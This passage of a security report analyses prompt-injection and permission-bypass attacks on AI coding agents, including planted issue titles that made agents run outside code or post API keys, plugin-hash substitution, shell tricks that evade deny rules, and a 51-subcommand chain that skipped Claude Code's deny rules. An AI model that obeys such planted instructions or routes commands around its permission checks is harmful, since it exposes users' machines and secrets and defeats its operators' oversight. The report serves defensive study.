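Tenet extended the method to services from Cloudflare and Datadog in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. Cloudflare's firewall records the exact text of each request it blocks. An attacker can therefore send a request that is certain to be blocked, and an agent will read its text when an analyst asks about blocked traffic. Tenet reported that the attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code in Cloudflare's recommended setup, which also let the agent change the company's domain settings.

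The claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable appears to rest on how many of them use these products, 42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog. But a company can use a firewall without having an agent that reads its logs, let alone one that can redirect the company's web traffic. Companies that do run such an agent can prevent the worst outcome by giving it a read-only token, though someone then has to make each configuration change by hand.

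The settings that start a tool server belong in the inventory too. For a server that runs on the same machine, they contain a command that the harness runs. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* reports on research by the security firm OX Security, which found that this command ran even if no working server started. Anthropic replied that this was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the file. That is a fair answer for a developer who reads the change before approving it, but not for an application that builds these settings from what its users type, as one that OX Security tested did. Teams can review changes to these settings as they review code, though this makes adding a server slower.

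### Web pages

Anyone can publish a web page, so restricting who can write to the agent through the web means restricting which sites it can read. fatherlinux (2026), in *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)*, relays a researcher's August 2026 finding that Claude Code ran the attacker's code in 60 to 80% of attempts when asked to summarize a malicious website. That rate is far above the averages in Anthropic's system cards, but this attack was built for a particular agent.

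A list of approved documentation sites is a reasonable default for coding work. It won't include every page developers need, such as a blog post that explains an obscure error. They can look up such pages in a separate session with no credentials or project access, then copy over the part they need. An approved site can still carry text from outsiders if it accepts comments or edits.

### Plugins and the reviewed version

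A plugin adds tools, instructions or scripts to an agent and usually runs with the user's privileges. Its author can change it after people have installed it. Marketplaces try to prevent this by pinning each plugin to a reviewed version. Git, the version control system that stores the plugin's code, identifies each saved version, or commit, by a hash, a long number computed from its contents. A reviewer approves one commit, the marketplace records its hash, and every agent is supposed to install exactly that code.

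In September 2026 the security company AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not check whether the plugin code they received from Git matched the pinned commit. Git accepts names chosen by the repository's owner as well as commit hashes, and under some conditions it could resolve a request for the pinned commit to different code. The agent would then run that code while the marketplace still showed the reviewed hash.

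This is an integrity flaw, not prompt injection. The model doesn't have to read a planted sentence or make a bad decision, so a model with perfect resistance to injection would have been just as exposed. The fix is ordinary code that compares the fetched plugin's hash with the pinned hash and refuses to load the plugin if they differ.

AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the substituted code could reach the plugin's existing users without any action on their part. The attacker had to control the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking it over. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that AIR had working demonstrations against all four agents. AIR had shown in separate research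 that repositories do change hands, counting 925 hijacked skills, a type of add-on, on 134,000 agents. AIR combines these results into a single attack that it calls "proven end to end", but the results came from separate demonstrations.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub said its platform doesn't allow names that imitate a commit hash, and the researchers objected that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. The objection is sound, since GitHub's restriction doesn't protect those plugins. Google has deprecated Gemini CLI, plans no fix, and directs users to its Antigravity tool.

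Updating the agent to a fixed version, where one exists, fully solves the problem. Copilot users without a fixed version can install only plugins hosted on GitHub, which blocks the variant that affects Copilot but excludes other hosts that Copilot supports. AIR notes that this does not protect Gemini CLI, so remaining Gemini CLI users should remove their plugins or switch to another tool. AIR also says that customers of its own marketplace were unaffected, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

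A verified pin only guarantees that the installed code is the code someone reviewed. If the reviewer missed a harmful instruction, every user still receives it. A company with many developers can keep its own copies of a few approved plugins and turn off background updates. Someone then has to review each new version, and developers don't get its security fixes until that review is done.

### Issues and pull requests that start an agent

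On December 21, 2025, the developers of Cline, a coding agent with a claimed five million installs, added a pipeline job in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, explains how an outsider could use this job to tamper with Cline's releases.

Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue, and the workflow inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt. Cline had pre-approved shell commands, file edits and web access for this job, so Claude Code did not block them. Khan tested the attack in a copy of the repository, using his own API key. A title containing instructions led Claude Opus 4.5 to install and run outside code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many attempts he made.

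Cline had limited the job's repository token, and the only secret the job could reach directly was the Anthropic API key. But the job could also write to a GitHub cache, which stores downloaded packages to save time between builds, and someone filling in the authority column might have missed this. The nightly release job read from the same cache, so altered packages could run inside the release job, which held the tokens for publishing Cline. Those tokens were meant for nightly test versions, but they could also publish production versions, because two of the registries tied tokens to the publisher and the third used one package for both.

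Khan reported this on January 1, 2026, and tried several more times to reach the company. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the job the same day. It also stopped using the cache in its publishing jobs and believed it had replaced its credentials. On February 17 someone used a still-valid npm token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline then told Khan that it had deleted the wrong token.

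The unauthorized version installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines. That version was available for about eight hours, and grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* reports about 4,000 downloads. The same access could have been used to install something much more harmful, but Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), rated the impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation didn't start its background service.

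grith, which publishes its account on a vendor blog, treats it as settled that the attacker obtained the token through an issue title. The primary account is more careful. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between January 31 and February 3, possibly with a tool he had released himself, and he considers the issue job the most obvious way in. He also writes that the initial route is unclear. The injection worked in Khan's copy and the token theft was real, but nobody has publicly established the connection between them.

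In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, published similar findings under the name "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists the affected products as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security problems. Guan put an instruction in a pull request's title, and the agent posted its own API key as a comment, according to OODA Loop's summary, *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*.

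In an account republished by ThreatCluster, Guan describes a comparable result with Gemini CLI Action, which processed a planted issue and comments and then posted its key publicly. Google paid a bounty of $1,337. Copilot Agent had three further protections at run time: it filtered environment variables, scanned output for secrets, and limited network access with a firewall. Guan reports that he got past all three. None of the attacks required the attacker to run a server, because an agent that is allowed to reply on GitHub can use its replies to publish what it finds.

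Under the ordinary pull request trigger, GitHub withholds a repository's secrets from changes submitted through a fork, an outsider's copy of the project. But an agent needs at least one secret, its model key, to run, so a team that wants automatic review of outside contributions may switch to the `pull_request_target` trigger, which makes the secrets available. Jobs started by new issues can also use them.

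This setting gives an attacker more advantages than any other in the inventory. On a laptop, the attacker has to wait until a developer asks about the right error or opens the right page. Here, opening an issue runs the agent at once, and the attacker can open another to try again, so a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection. If the agent replies in public, the attacker can see how it responded and revise the text. The secrets may control releases used by far more people than work on the project. Nobody sees a strange command before it runs, which leaves the harness as the security boundary, as Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) puts it in covering related findings from Novee Security.

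The surest option is not to run an agent on public triggers. Cline chose this, and its maintainers lost their automatic first response. A project can instead run the agent only after a maintainer has read the issue and added a label. The agent must then receive the text the maintainer read, because the issue's author can edit it later. But a maintainer has to read every issue first, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

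If the agent must read issues immediately, it should have as little access as possible. Khan recommends removing shell and editing tools and leaving only file reads and the few GitHub commands that triage needs, though the agent then can't run the code to reproduce a bug. A stricter design uses two jobs. The first reads the issue with no repository secrets and no permission to post, and returns one label from a fixed list. The second checks that the label is on the list and applies it, without reading the issue. An injected instruction can then do little more than cause a wrong label, but the agent can no longer write a helpful reply. The first job still needs a key to access the model, and commands the agent runs must not be able to read that key.

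Release jobs need separate protection, whatever the project decides about issues. Khan advises against using shared caches in any job that can publish, though building without them takes a few minutes longer. He also recommends publishing nightly versions under a separate package name, with credentials that cannot publish production versions. People who test nightly builds would then have to switch packages. Plate recommends trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a release from an approved pipeline job without a stored token. He adds that maintainers must turn off publishing with the older tokens. Otherwise a forgotten token still works, as one did at Cline eight days after the company believed it had replaced them all.

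## Writing rules for shell commands

Cline's issue job could run any shell command because its workflow had approved the whole tool in advance. Most teams want something narrower, such as an agent that can run tests but can't push code, so they write permission rules for particular commands. Each rule compares the text of a proposed command with a pattern. But the shell changes that text before running it, so a rule can approve or miss commands its author didn't anticipate.

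### The text a rule checks and the command that runs

When a shell such as Bash receives a line, it removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, expands wildcards into lists of files, and sometimes runs one command to produce part of another. For example, if an agent proposes `ls "$HOME"`, the text doesn't contain the folder's name, and Bash fills it in. Developers use these features every day, but the features also let many different texts produce the same command, so a rule written for one may not match the others.

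A rule can also match the right program and still allow actions the developer didn't intend. Most developers would readily let an agent use `find`, which searches for files, but `find` also has options that delete the files it finds or run another program on them. An allow rule for `find` in Claude Code used to approve these options along with ordinary searches. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists the fix under version 2.1.113, from April 17.

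The same version fixed a gap in deny rules. Some programs, such as `sudo` and `watch`, run another command. Putting one of these wrappers before a forbidden command kept it from matching its deny rule, because the text then began with the wrapper's name. Claude Code now applies deny rules to the command that follows such a wrapper.

Looking past a wrapper is safe for a deny rule but can be unsafe for an allow rule, so Claude Code treats the two differently. For example, a rule that allows every `watch` command doesn't approve whatever program `watch` would start. Similarly, Anthropic says that deny rules ignore any variables set before the program name, while allow rules ignore only certain variables known to be safe. When the check is inconclusive, the developer gets an unnecessary prompt or refusal, which is annoying but harmless.

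### What each kind of check can establish

Harnesses check commands in four main ways, and many combine several of them.

| Design | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Match the raw text | Whether certain characters appear in the command | What the shell will turn those characters into |
| Split the text into tokens | Which words the program will receive once the quotation marks are gone | Whether a quoted word contains another command, or what the program's options do |
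| Parse the command's structure | Where each command starts and ends, including nested ones | Values that exist only at run time, or what the program's options do |
| Allow only known forms | That someone approved this form in advance | What the approved program does after it starts |

Codex and Claude Code both parse commands, but they handle difficult ones differently. Codex matches its rules against a list of arguments. It splits a script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by simple operators. If the script contains a variable, a wildcard, a redirection or a nested command, Codex applies the rules to the whole script as a single item.

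OpenAI calls this conservative, which is true for allow rules, since a rule that allows `git add` can't approve a complicated script that contains it. But by the same logic, a rule that forbids a program wouldn't match a complicated script that contains the program's name, so the sandbox and the approval setting would have to stop it. Anyone relying on `forbidden` rules in Codex should keep both turned on.

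Claude Code applies deny and ask rules to commands nested inside other commands or loops, although a limit of 50 subcommands once weakened this for very long commands. If it can't fully parse a command, it asks for approval rather than treating the command as read-only.

An allowlist approves known command forms, and anything else triggers an approval prompt or is refused. If its author forgets a form, the agent has to wait or do without, whereas a form forgotten in a denylist runs unless something else stops it. Allowlists have this advantage regardless of the parser's quality. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a mixture of the two, in which common harmless commands run without approval and rules can block specific dangerous ones or send them for review. One of its sample rules allows the `gh` tool only to view and list pull requests.

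Allow rules can still be much broader than they look. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* included `Bash(git * main)` in a sample list of allow rules. The wildcard matches anything between `git` and `main`, including the subcommand and any option that makes `git` run another program. Claude Code now warns at startup about allow rules like this. `Bash(git log *)` is better because the wildcard comes after the subcommand, so the rule can approve only `git log`.

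Tools that run a command inside a development environment, such as `npx` and `docker exec`, need similar care. A wildcard rule for `devbox run`, for example, allows any command the agent puts after it. Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command, such as `devbox run npm test`. This takes longer to set up and has to be repeated whenever the project adds a tool.

Rules that restrict a program's arguments are the least reliable. Suppose a team allows `curl`, which sends web requests, only when a GitHub address follows it. The rule won't match harmless requests that put an option before the address, and it can't detect when a server redirects a request to another site. Anthropic suggests denying `curl` and similar programs and having the agent use Claude Code's own web tool, which can check the site's name directly. The team still needs the sandbox's network limits, because a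 deny rule for `curl` doesn't cover every way of starting it.

Codex can catch some of these mistakes when it loads a rule. A rule can include examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks the rule against them. The examples cover only cases the rule's writer thought of, but writing a few that shouldn't match often reveals that a pattern is too broad.

### What GuardFall found in eleven open-source agents

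Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published on June 30, 2026, examined how eleven popular open-source agents handle the difference between a command's text and what the shell runs. For each agent with a command check, the researchers took the check from the agent's source code and gave it commands that relied on long-known shell features. They then ran the agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6, planted instructions in places such as README files and tool servers, and tested whether a marker file had changed.

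Ten of the eleven agents were exploitable, for four different reasons:

- **Raw-text checks that failed.** Hermes, opencode and Goose compared patterns with the text of the command. Goose missed 22 of 23 test cases and opencode missed all 16. Hermes had 30 patterns, but they didn't protect it against any of the five kinds of rewriting that Adversa tried.
- **Token checks with gaps.** Roo Code missed 4 of 18 cases, and an optional check in Cline missed 2 of 13.
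- **No automatic check.** Aider, Plandex and Open Interpreter relied on a person to approve commands, and each had a setting that removed the person.
- **A sandbox that users can turn off.** OpenHands and SWE-agent ran commands in a container by default. A documented setting ran them directly on the developer's machine, where no other check applied.

The result for opencode shows that parsing alone isn't enough. Opencode parsed each command into parts but matched its patterns against their raw text, which the shell would then change.

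Only five of the agents counted in "ten of eleven" had a text or token check that Adversa defeated, so the figure does not mean that ten command checks failed. The two agents with containers were protected in their default settings. When SWE-agent ran a destructive command in its container, the marker file on the host didn't change. The test cases varied from agent to agent, so the scores are a poor basis for ranking the agents.

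One of the attack's two preconditions, according to Adversa's report, is that the model proposes the harmful command. Sonnet 4.6 refused when asked for the command directly, but often proposed it when a project file presented it as a routine step. In one test with Cline, the model detected an injection from a tool server and proposed only a harmless search. When the researchers reworded the instruction to sound more authoritative, the model proposed a search that deleted files. Cline did not block it because the operator had allowed `find`.

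The other precondition is that no person or sandbox stops the command, which requires an automatic mode or a disabled sandbox. A malicious repository can sometimes create this condition without the developer's help. Aider, for example, could load a project's configuration file that turned on automatic testing and set the test command, which then ran after the first edit the developer accepted. Adversa also says that build pipelines turn on automatic execution by default, which is plausible for unattended jobs, but it gives no figures.

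Adversa sells AI security services, but it describes its method in detail and reports attempts that failed, so the results for these eleven agents are fairly convincing. They are weaker evidence about other products. Codex wasn't among the eleven, and Adversa left out closed-source agents such as Claude Code, although it expects to find the same weaknesses in them. Adversa used a single model for the live tests. A newer model might refuse more of the planted instructions, so fewer attacks would succeed, but the checks would still have the same flaws.

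### How Continue evaluates a command

The eleventh agent was Continue, a coding assistant that runs in code editors and on the command line. Its evaluator takes each proposed command through five stages:

1. It splits the command into the words that the shell will use, with the quotation marks already removed. Later stages can then compare their rules with the program's actual name.
2. It looks for variables. The evaluator can't be sure what the shell will put in a variable's place, so any command that contains one needs approval, regardless of the program.
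3. It looks for commands nested inside the main one. Each inner command goes through the same evaluation, and the outer command can't receive a more lenient decision than the inner one.
4. It checks where the command sends its output. If one program passes its output to a shell or to an interpreter such as Python, that output may run as code. The evaluator doesn't try to interpret the output and asks for approval.
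5. It compares the command with a fixed list of destructive forms, such as formatting a disk or deleting a system folder. It blocks these even if the user's settings allow them.

In Adversa's tests, none of 21 disguised commands passed without permission. The evaluator also caught all 12 commands that were openly destructive. Continue blocked or asked about all 24 harmful commands when Adversa ran it in its default mode with a live model.

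The design works because the second and fourth stages pass the decision to the user when the evaluator lacks information, instead of trying to predict everything the shell will do. This produces many unnecessary prompts. Reading a file in the home folder can require approval because the path contains a variable, and so can creating a folder named after the current month. Adversa reports several such prompts per session and acknowledges that they push people toward automatic modes.

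Continue's command-line option for automatic mode, `--auto`, treats "needs approval" as approved. With this option, 18 of the 24 harmful commands ran or would have run, and two of them changed the marker file. The other six were on the fixed list, which still applied. The evaluator had classified the commands correctly, but the program around it overrode most of its decisions.

Adversa proposes making the command-line version follow those decisions, as the editor does. If nobody is there to answer, the program would have to refuse the command, as Claude Code does in `claude -p` runs. An unattended job that regularly uses variables would then fail until someone rewrote its commands or allowed the exact ones it needs.

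Even in its default mode, the evaluator misses some nested commands inside quoted text, and its fixed list covers only the most common destructive options, according to Adversa's own report. Adversa's lead researcher, Omer Ben Simon, told SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* that only one agent "closes" the gap, but these omissions remain. Adversa also overstates the evaluator's reliability by calling it "sound". It is a good filter for an agent that has to run on a developer's own machine, and most of its mistakes are overly cautious.

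Adversa estimates that an experienced engineer could build a similar evaluator in two days. Maintainers of an open-source agent could add one directly. Users of Claude Code can't change its parser, but they could write a hook that applies the same five stages, because a hook receives the full text of each command before the command runs. They would have to maintain that code, including fixing it when it blocks a colleague's legitimate work.

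### Why denylists stay incomplete

Continue's fixed list is short because its other stages do most of the checking. Many teams rely on a denylist alone, and even with perfect parsing they would have to think of every program that can do what they want to prevent. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) measures how often people succeed at this.

They collected 1,709 denylists, with 13,332 rules in total, from public GitHub projects: 1,000 for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex. One was meant to keep an agent from displaying `.env` files, which often contain passwords. It blocked six common programs that print text, but other ordinary programs can also print a file, including ones people use to copy or compare files.

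Chen and Lin's tool, ShellSieve, searches for such omissions automatically. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the documentation of each program on a standard Debian Linux system and suggests ways the program might perform one of seven file operations, such as reading, writing or deleting a file. ShellSieve then tries each suggestion in a sandbox and counts only those that work. To test whether a program can read files, for instance, it puts a unique marker in a file and checks whether the marker appears in the output. If a suggestion fails, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to correct the suggestion.

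A denylist is incomplete for an operation if it blocks at least one program that can perform the operation but misses another. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were incomplete, depending on the operation. Lists from popular projects were incomplete somewhat less often for some operations, but the rate never fell below 44.4% for any group of projects.

The percentages probably overstate how often the lists failed to do what their writers intended. Chen and Lin infer a list's purpose from the programs it blocks. If a team blocks `curl` to prevent downloads, its list can count as an attempt to prevent file writing, because `curl` can save files, even though the team may not have cared about other ways of writing them. On the other hand, the model may have missed programs that could do the same things as the blocked ones, and the study didn't cover network operations.

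A command that matches no rule usually goes to a person or a classifier, so a missing denylist entry doesn't mean the command will run. Chen and Lin argue that people approve most requests without thinking, so the denylist has to provide most of the protection. That may be true of some users, but the study tested only the lists, not the people or classifiers behind them.

To block file reading completely, a list of blocked programs would need 217 more entries on average, compared with 97 for writing and 54 for deletion. Adding them all would also block many programs that developers need for other purposes, and the list would go out of date whenever someone installed new software. A rule that names the protected file is shorter and covers more, though in Claude Code it still needs the sandbox to stop programs that open the file indirectly.

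Chen and Lin examined why authors omit programs from their lists. Less widely used programs were more likely to be missing, which suggests that some authors hadn't heard of them. Programs that could perform several of the seven operations were also missing more often, from a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that could perform only one. Authors may leave these versatile programs off deliberately because they need them.

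The researchers also tested whether rule writers miss programs whose dangerous uses are obscure, and concluded that they don't. Among programs whose short help page mentioned an operation, 40.1% were confirmed ways around a list, compared with 5.7% of the others. But most of the others probably couldn't perform the operation at all, so the comparison shows that the help pages are accurate and is only weak evidence about what rule writers overlook.

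Vendors can also overlook programs that run arbitrary code. In auto mode, Claude Code has a built-in list of such programs, including Python, Bash and several package managers. It sends commands that use them to the action classifier, even if a user's allow rule would approve them. Chen and Lin found by experiment that the list omitted a text-processing program that is present on every Unix-like system and can start a shell.

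The practical effect was smaller than Chen and Lin's word "bypass" might suggest. Claude Code's list doesn't forbid the programs on it, and the missing program could skip the classifier only if an allow rule covered it. But a developer could easily write such a rule, since the program looks like a harmless text editing tool. Chen and Lin reported the omission to Anthropic, which was still reviewing it when they wrote the paper. Until a developer knows that it is fixed, it is sensible to avoid broad allow rules for text-processing tools that can start other programs.

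The whole search took three hours and cost $25 in model fees. That makes it practical for a large company to test its own denylist, but an attacker who finds a project's list on GitHub can afford the same search.

### Commands that fetch what they run

Some commands run an attacker's code even though their text is harmless and means exactly what it appears to mean. Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrated this for 0DIN, Mozilla's program for finding security flaws in AI systems, in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (2026).

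Researchers built a project with ordinary setup instructions and asked Claude Code to get it running. The project's Python package would not run until it was initialized, and its error message gave the command for doing so. Claude Code ran that command, as a developer probably would have. The command started a setup script that fetched text from a DNS record and ran it as a shell command. The attacker controlled that text and used it to gain remote access to the machine with the developer's privileges.

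Neither a tokenizer nor a parser would have helped, because the proposed command contained nothing to decode. A deny rule would have had to name this project's initialization command in advance. The attacker could also change the downloaded text at any time without changing the project.

Hall and Engelbrecht say that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch the attack. This is true of the text that finally ran, but the repository did contain a setup script that would plainly run whatever it downloaded. A careful reviewer could have objected to that without knowing what the download contained. The write-up shows that the attack can work, but not how often, and it omits the model, the permission mode and the number of attempts.

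They recommend that agents show what a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* repeats this advice. Showing the scripts is practical and would have exposed the suspicious line in this case. Showing the downloads is harder because the harness would have to fetch them before the script does and then make sure the script receives the same text. A script also may not choose what to download until it is running.

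The same limit affects allow rules that almost every project uses. In a JavaScript project, `npm test` runs whatever command the file `package.json` defines as the test. If an agent can edit that file and has permission to run `npm test`, it can run almost anything. Adversa demonstrated a similar attack on Plandex. The agent ran `make test`, and a step planted in the project's Makefile deleted the developer's cloud credentials. Continue's evaluator could have checked only the words `make test`.

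A team can require approval for changes to files that define build and test commands. This catches edits by the agent, though it interrupts legitimate work on the build. It doesn't help if the repository was malicious from the start, in which case the developer has to read the scripts before running them or run the project in an environment with nothing worth stealing.

### Accidents and attackers

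Deny rules work well against accidents. If a model mistakenly tries to publish its work, it will probably write `git push` in the usual way, since no one is trying to get past the rule, and a rule against `git push` will stop it. Codex can also return the rule's written reason, which can tell the model to open a pull request instead. A short list of damaging mistakes is enough for this purpose, though unusual forms of a command are worth adding if they have caused trouble before.

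An accidental command can still take an unusual form. For example, an agent working on several projects at once might have a good reason to put an option between `git` and `push`. If a single mistaken push would be serious, the team should also protect the branch on the server or give the agent credentials that can't push.

The same rule offers much less protection against an attacker who can influence the command, because the attacker can try different wordings on their own copy of the agent until one gets past the rule. Anthropic says that a deny rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program." The sandbox's limits don't depend on the wording, according to a guide from the University of Vermont. No permission rule controls what a shell command does once it is running, according to lecture slides from UT Austin.

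A rule that denies the whole Bash tool can't be evaded by rewording a command, because Claude Code removes the tool from the model's context. The agent can then no longer run tests, but this matters little for a job that only reads issues and suggests labels. The team must also check that no tool server offers another way to run commands.

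## Long and compound commands

A compound command is one shell line that joins several commands. In early 2026, if a compound command had more than 50 parts, Claude Code stopped comparing them with the user's deny rules and asked the user whether to run the whole line.

### The 50-subcommand limit

Claude Code splits a compound command into subcommands and checks each one. According to an internal Anthropic ticket, this analysis was freezing the interface on complex commands, so engineers limited it to 50 subcommands. Above that limit, the program returned "ask" without checking the deny rules. A code comment described 50 as generous because "legitimate user commands don't split that wide", and asking as the safe default when the program couldn't prove a command safe.

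Outsiders could read that comment because Anthropic mistakenly included a debugging file in Claude Code 2.1.88, released on March 31, 2026, that let people reconstruct the source code, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak*. Adversa AI, which later published GuardFall, studied the code and described the limit on April 2 in *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026).

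Adversa set a deny rule for `curl` and asked Claude Code to run a `curl` command. Claude Code refused. Adversa then asked it to run a compound command with 50 subcommands that did nothing, followed by the same `curl` command as the 51st. This time Claude Code displayed a permission prompt, and choosing "Yes" would run `curl` despite the rule.

The leaked code already contained a fix, a newer parser Anthropic had written that checked deny rules before it stopped analyzing a complex command. But Adversa AI found that public builds still used the older parser.

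Adversa was mainly concerned about a malicious repository whose CLAUDE.md file could list dozens of plausible build steps, with one near the end that sends credentials to the attacker. If a developer asked Claude Code to build the project, it might generate a single long command with the harmful step past the limit.

For that attack to work, the model must accept the instructions and join the steps into one line, and someone or something must then approve it. The two tests used direct requests, so they demonstrate the fault in the harness but not how often a planted file would produce such a command. Adversa told SecurityWeek that the model refused some obviously malicious payloads during testing, but that a more convincing injection could get past it. This is likely, given how often planted build steps have worked elsewhere.

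### How well Adversa's claims hold up

In Adversa's test, Claude Code showed a prompt with the message "Command splits into 51 subcommands, too many to safety-check individually." Yet Adversa says that Claude Code "silently" ignored deny rules and gave the developer no warning. SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* says more accurately that Claude Code asked the user instead of denying the command.

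Adversa still has a point. The prompt disclosed that the check was incomplete, but not that it had skipped the user's deny rules or that the line contained `curl`. A developer who had forbidden `curl` could reasonably assume that Claude Code would have refused any line containing it, and so read the prompt as a question about the other commands.

The claim that security checks "cost too many tokens" is weaker. The recorded problem was a frozen interface. Companies bill for model use by the token, but comparing a command with a deny rule is ordinary code that runs on the developer's machine. Adversa AI itself calls it "cheap string matching" when it proposes a repair. Checking 51 subcommands against 20 deny rules would take 1,020 comparisons, which a laptop can finish in a small fraction of a second.

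Adversa names full parsing and the security validators as the expensive steps but gives no evidence that either called a model. Its broader worry that companies will skip safety checks to save money makes more sense for action classifiers, because each review is a model call that costs money.

Anthropic's engineers and Adversa also disagreed about how unusual such long commands are. Adversa considers 50 steps normal for a large project with many separately built parts. Such a project may need that many steps, but a build tool or script usually runs them, so they rarely appear together on one shell line. Neither side gives any counts. Adversa is right, however, that the comment should not have been about what users type, because the model writes most of the commands in Claude Code, and a stranger's text can influence what it writes.

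Adversa says that only developers with deny rules were affected. But in a passage quoted by SecurityWeek, it says that commands over the limit also skipped the security validators and command injection detection. Developers without deny rules therefore also had to answer the prompt without those checks. The report rates the flaw "critical" in its title and "high" in its summary table. "High" seems more appropriate for interactive sessions, where someone still had to approve the command.

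### When nobody can answer the prompt

The rating depends partly on what "ask" does in an unattended run. Adversa says in one part of its report that the prompt "auto-approves" in build pipelines, and in another that it either auto-approves or blocks the workflow. Adversa describes no test of an unattended run.

According to Anthropic's documentation, ordinary `claude -p` runs now treat "ask" as a refusal by default. Companies that build their own tools on Claude Code still need to take care, because a calling program that approves every request will also allow commands marked "ask".

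How these runs behaved in April 2026 is less certain. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026) lists an option, added in September, that makes them deny anything that would trigger a prompt. The option would have had little purpose if every earlier run already did this, which suggests, though only indirectly, that some did not.

The strongest case for Adversa's claim involves `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips most prompts but is supposed to keep enforcing deny rules. On April 9, Anthropic fixed a fault that let compound commands avoid prompts that should have appeared even in this mode and in auto mode. If a deny rule turned into a prompt and the mode then skipped it, the forbidden command would run without approval. Unattended jobs in `bypassPermissions` mode may have been exposed to this in early April, but neither Anthropic nor Adversa has published a test of the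 50-subcommand limit in that mode.

### What the fix record establishes

An April 4 note in an updated copy of Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* says Anthropic "seemingly" fixed the flaw in version 2.1.90, under the name "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation".

That phrase does appear in Anthropic's changelog for 2.1.90, but in a list of fixes to Claude Code's PowerShell tool, which was then an optional preview for Windows. Adversa found its flaw in the code that checks commands for Bash, a different shell. The phrase also describes a different trigger, a command that the program fails to parse, whereas in Adversa's test the program had parsed the command well enough to count 51 subcommands.

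The dates don't show whether Anthropic repaired both tools. Version 2.1.90 came out on April 1, one day after the leak and one day before Adversa published. Anthropic could have made both repairs in that release and described only one. Adversa doesn't report repeating its test on the new version, and its word "seemingly" suggests that it relied on the changelog. Some coverage assumed that a patch existed. VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains*, for example, tells teams to verify that every installation "is patched".

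No changelog entry from 2.1.90 to 2.1.114, released on April 18, mentions the 50-subcommand limit. The flaw may have been fixed anyway, because Anthropic doesn't list every security fix. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* relays reports that Anthropic fixed a separate sandbox flaw in March without assigning a CVE or mentioning it in the release notes.

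In its November 2026 guide to permissions, Anthropic says that a deny rule applies when any subcommand matches it. The guide gives no exception for the number of subcommands, so the behavior Adversa found would now contradict it. Since version 2.1.246, released in August, Claude Code has also always required approval for a line that ends with an unfinished `&&` or `||`, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026).

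The flaw is therefore probably fixed, but the public record doesn't establish which version fixed it or how. Neither Anthropic nor Adversa appears to have published an advisory or a retest.

Under a newer limit, Anthropic says, commands longer than 10,000 characters "always prompt" because they exceed what the analysis can parse. If part of such a command matches a deny rule, this statement implies a prompt, but the guide's other statement implies a refusal. Adversa's test command was a few hundred characters long, so a successful retest of it wouldn't show which happens. A team that depends on a deny rule can test a harmless command that the rule forbids, below and above each limit, in the version it uses.

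### Failing open and failing closed

Any check can fail to finish because the input is too long, a service is down, or a settings file contains a mistake. A program fails open if it then allows the action, and fails closed if it blocks the action.

Asking the user is stricter than running a command but weaker than refusing it, so whether asking is safe depends on what should have happened otherwise. Anthropic requires manual approval when a command matches no rule, which it calls "fail-closed matching". That is reasonable, because asking is stricter than running the command. But if the user has already forbidden the command, asking is weaker than the refusal they configured. The comment in the leaked code did not distinguish between these cases.

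Suppose a project has 60 packages and the agent joins their build commands into one line. If the harness fails open, the build starts at once, along with anything an attacker has planted in it. If the harness requires approval, the developer has to read 60 commands or approve them unread. In an unattended run where approval requests are refused automatically, the build doesn't run.

If the harness fails closed, the agent can split the line into two lines of 30 commands and lose very little time, provided the refusal message includes the reason. But the agent might instead write all 60 commands to a script and run it. The harness would receive one short command, and its rules wouldn't apply to the commands inside the script. A strict length limit can therefore lead the agent to bypass the rules, which is one reason to use a sandbox as well.

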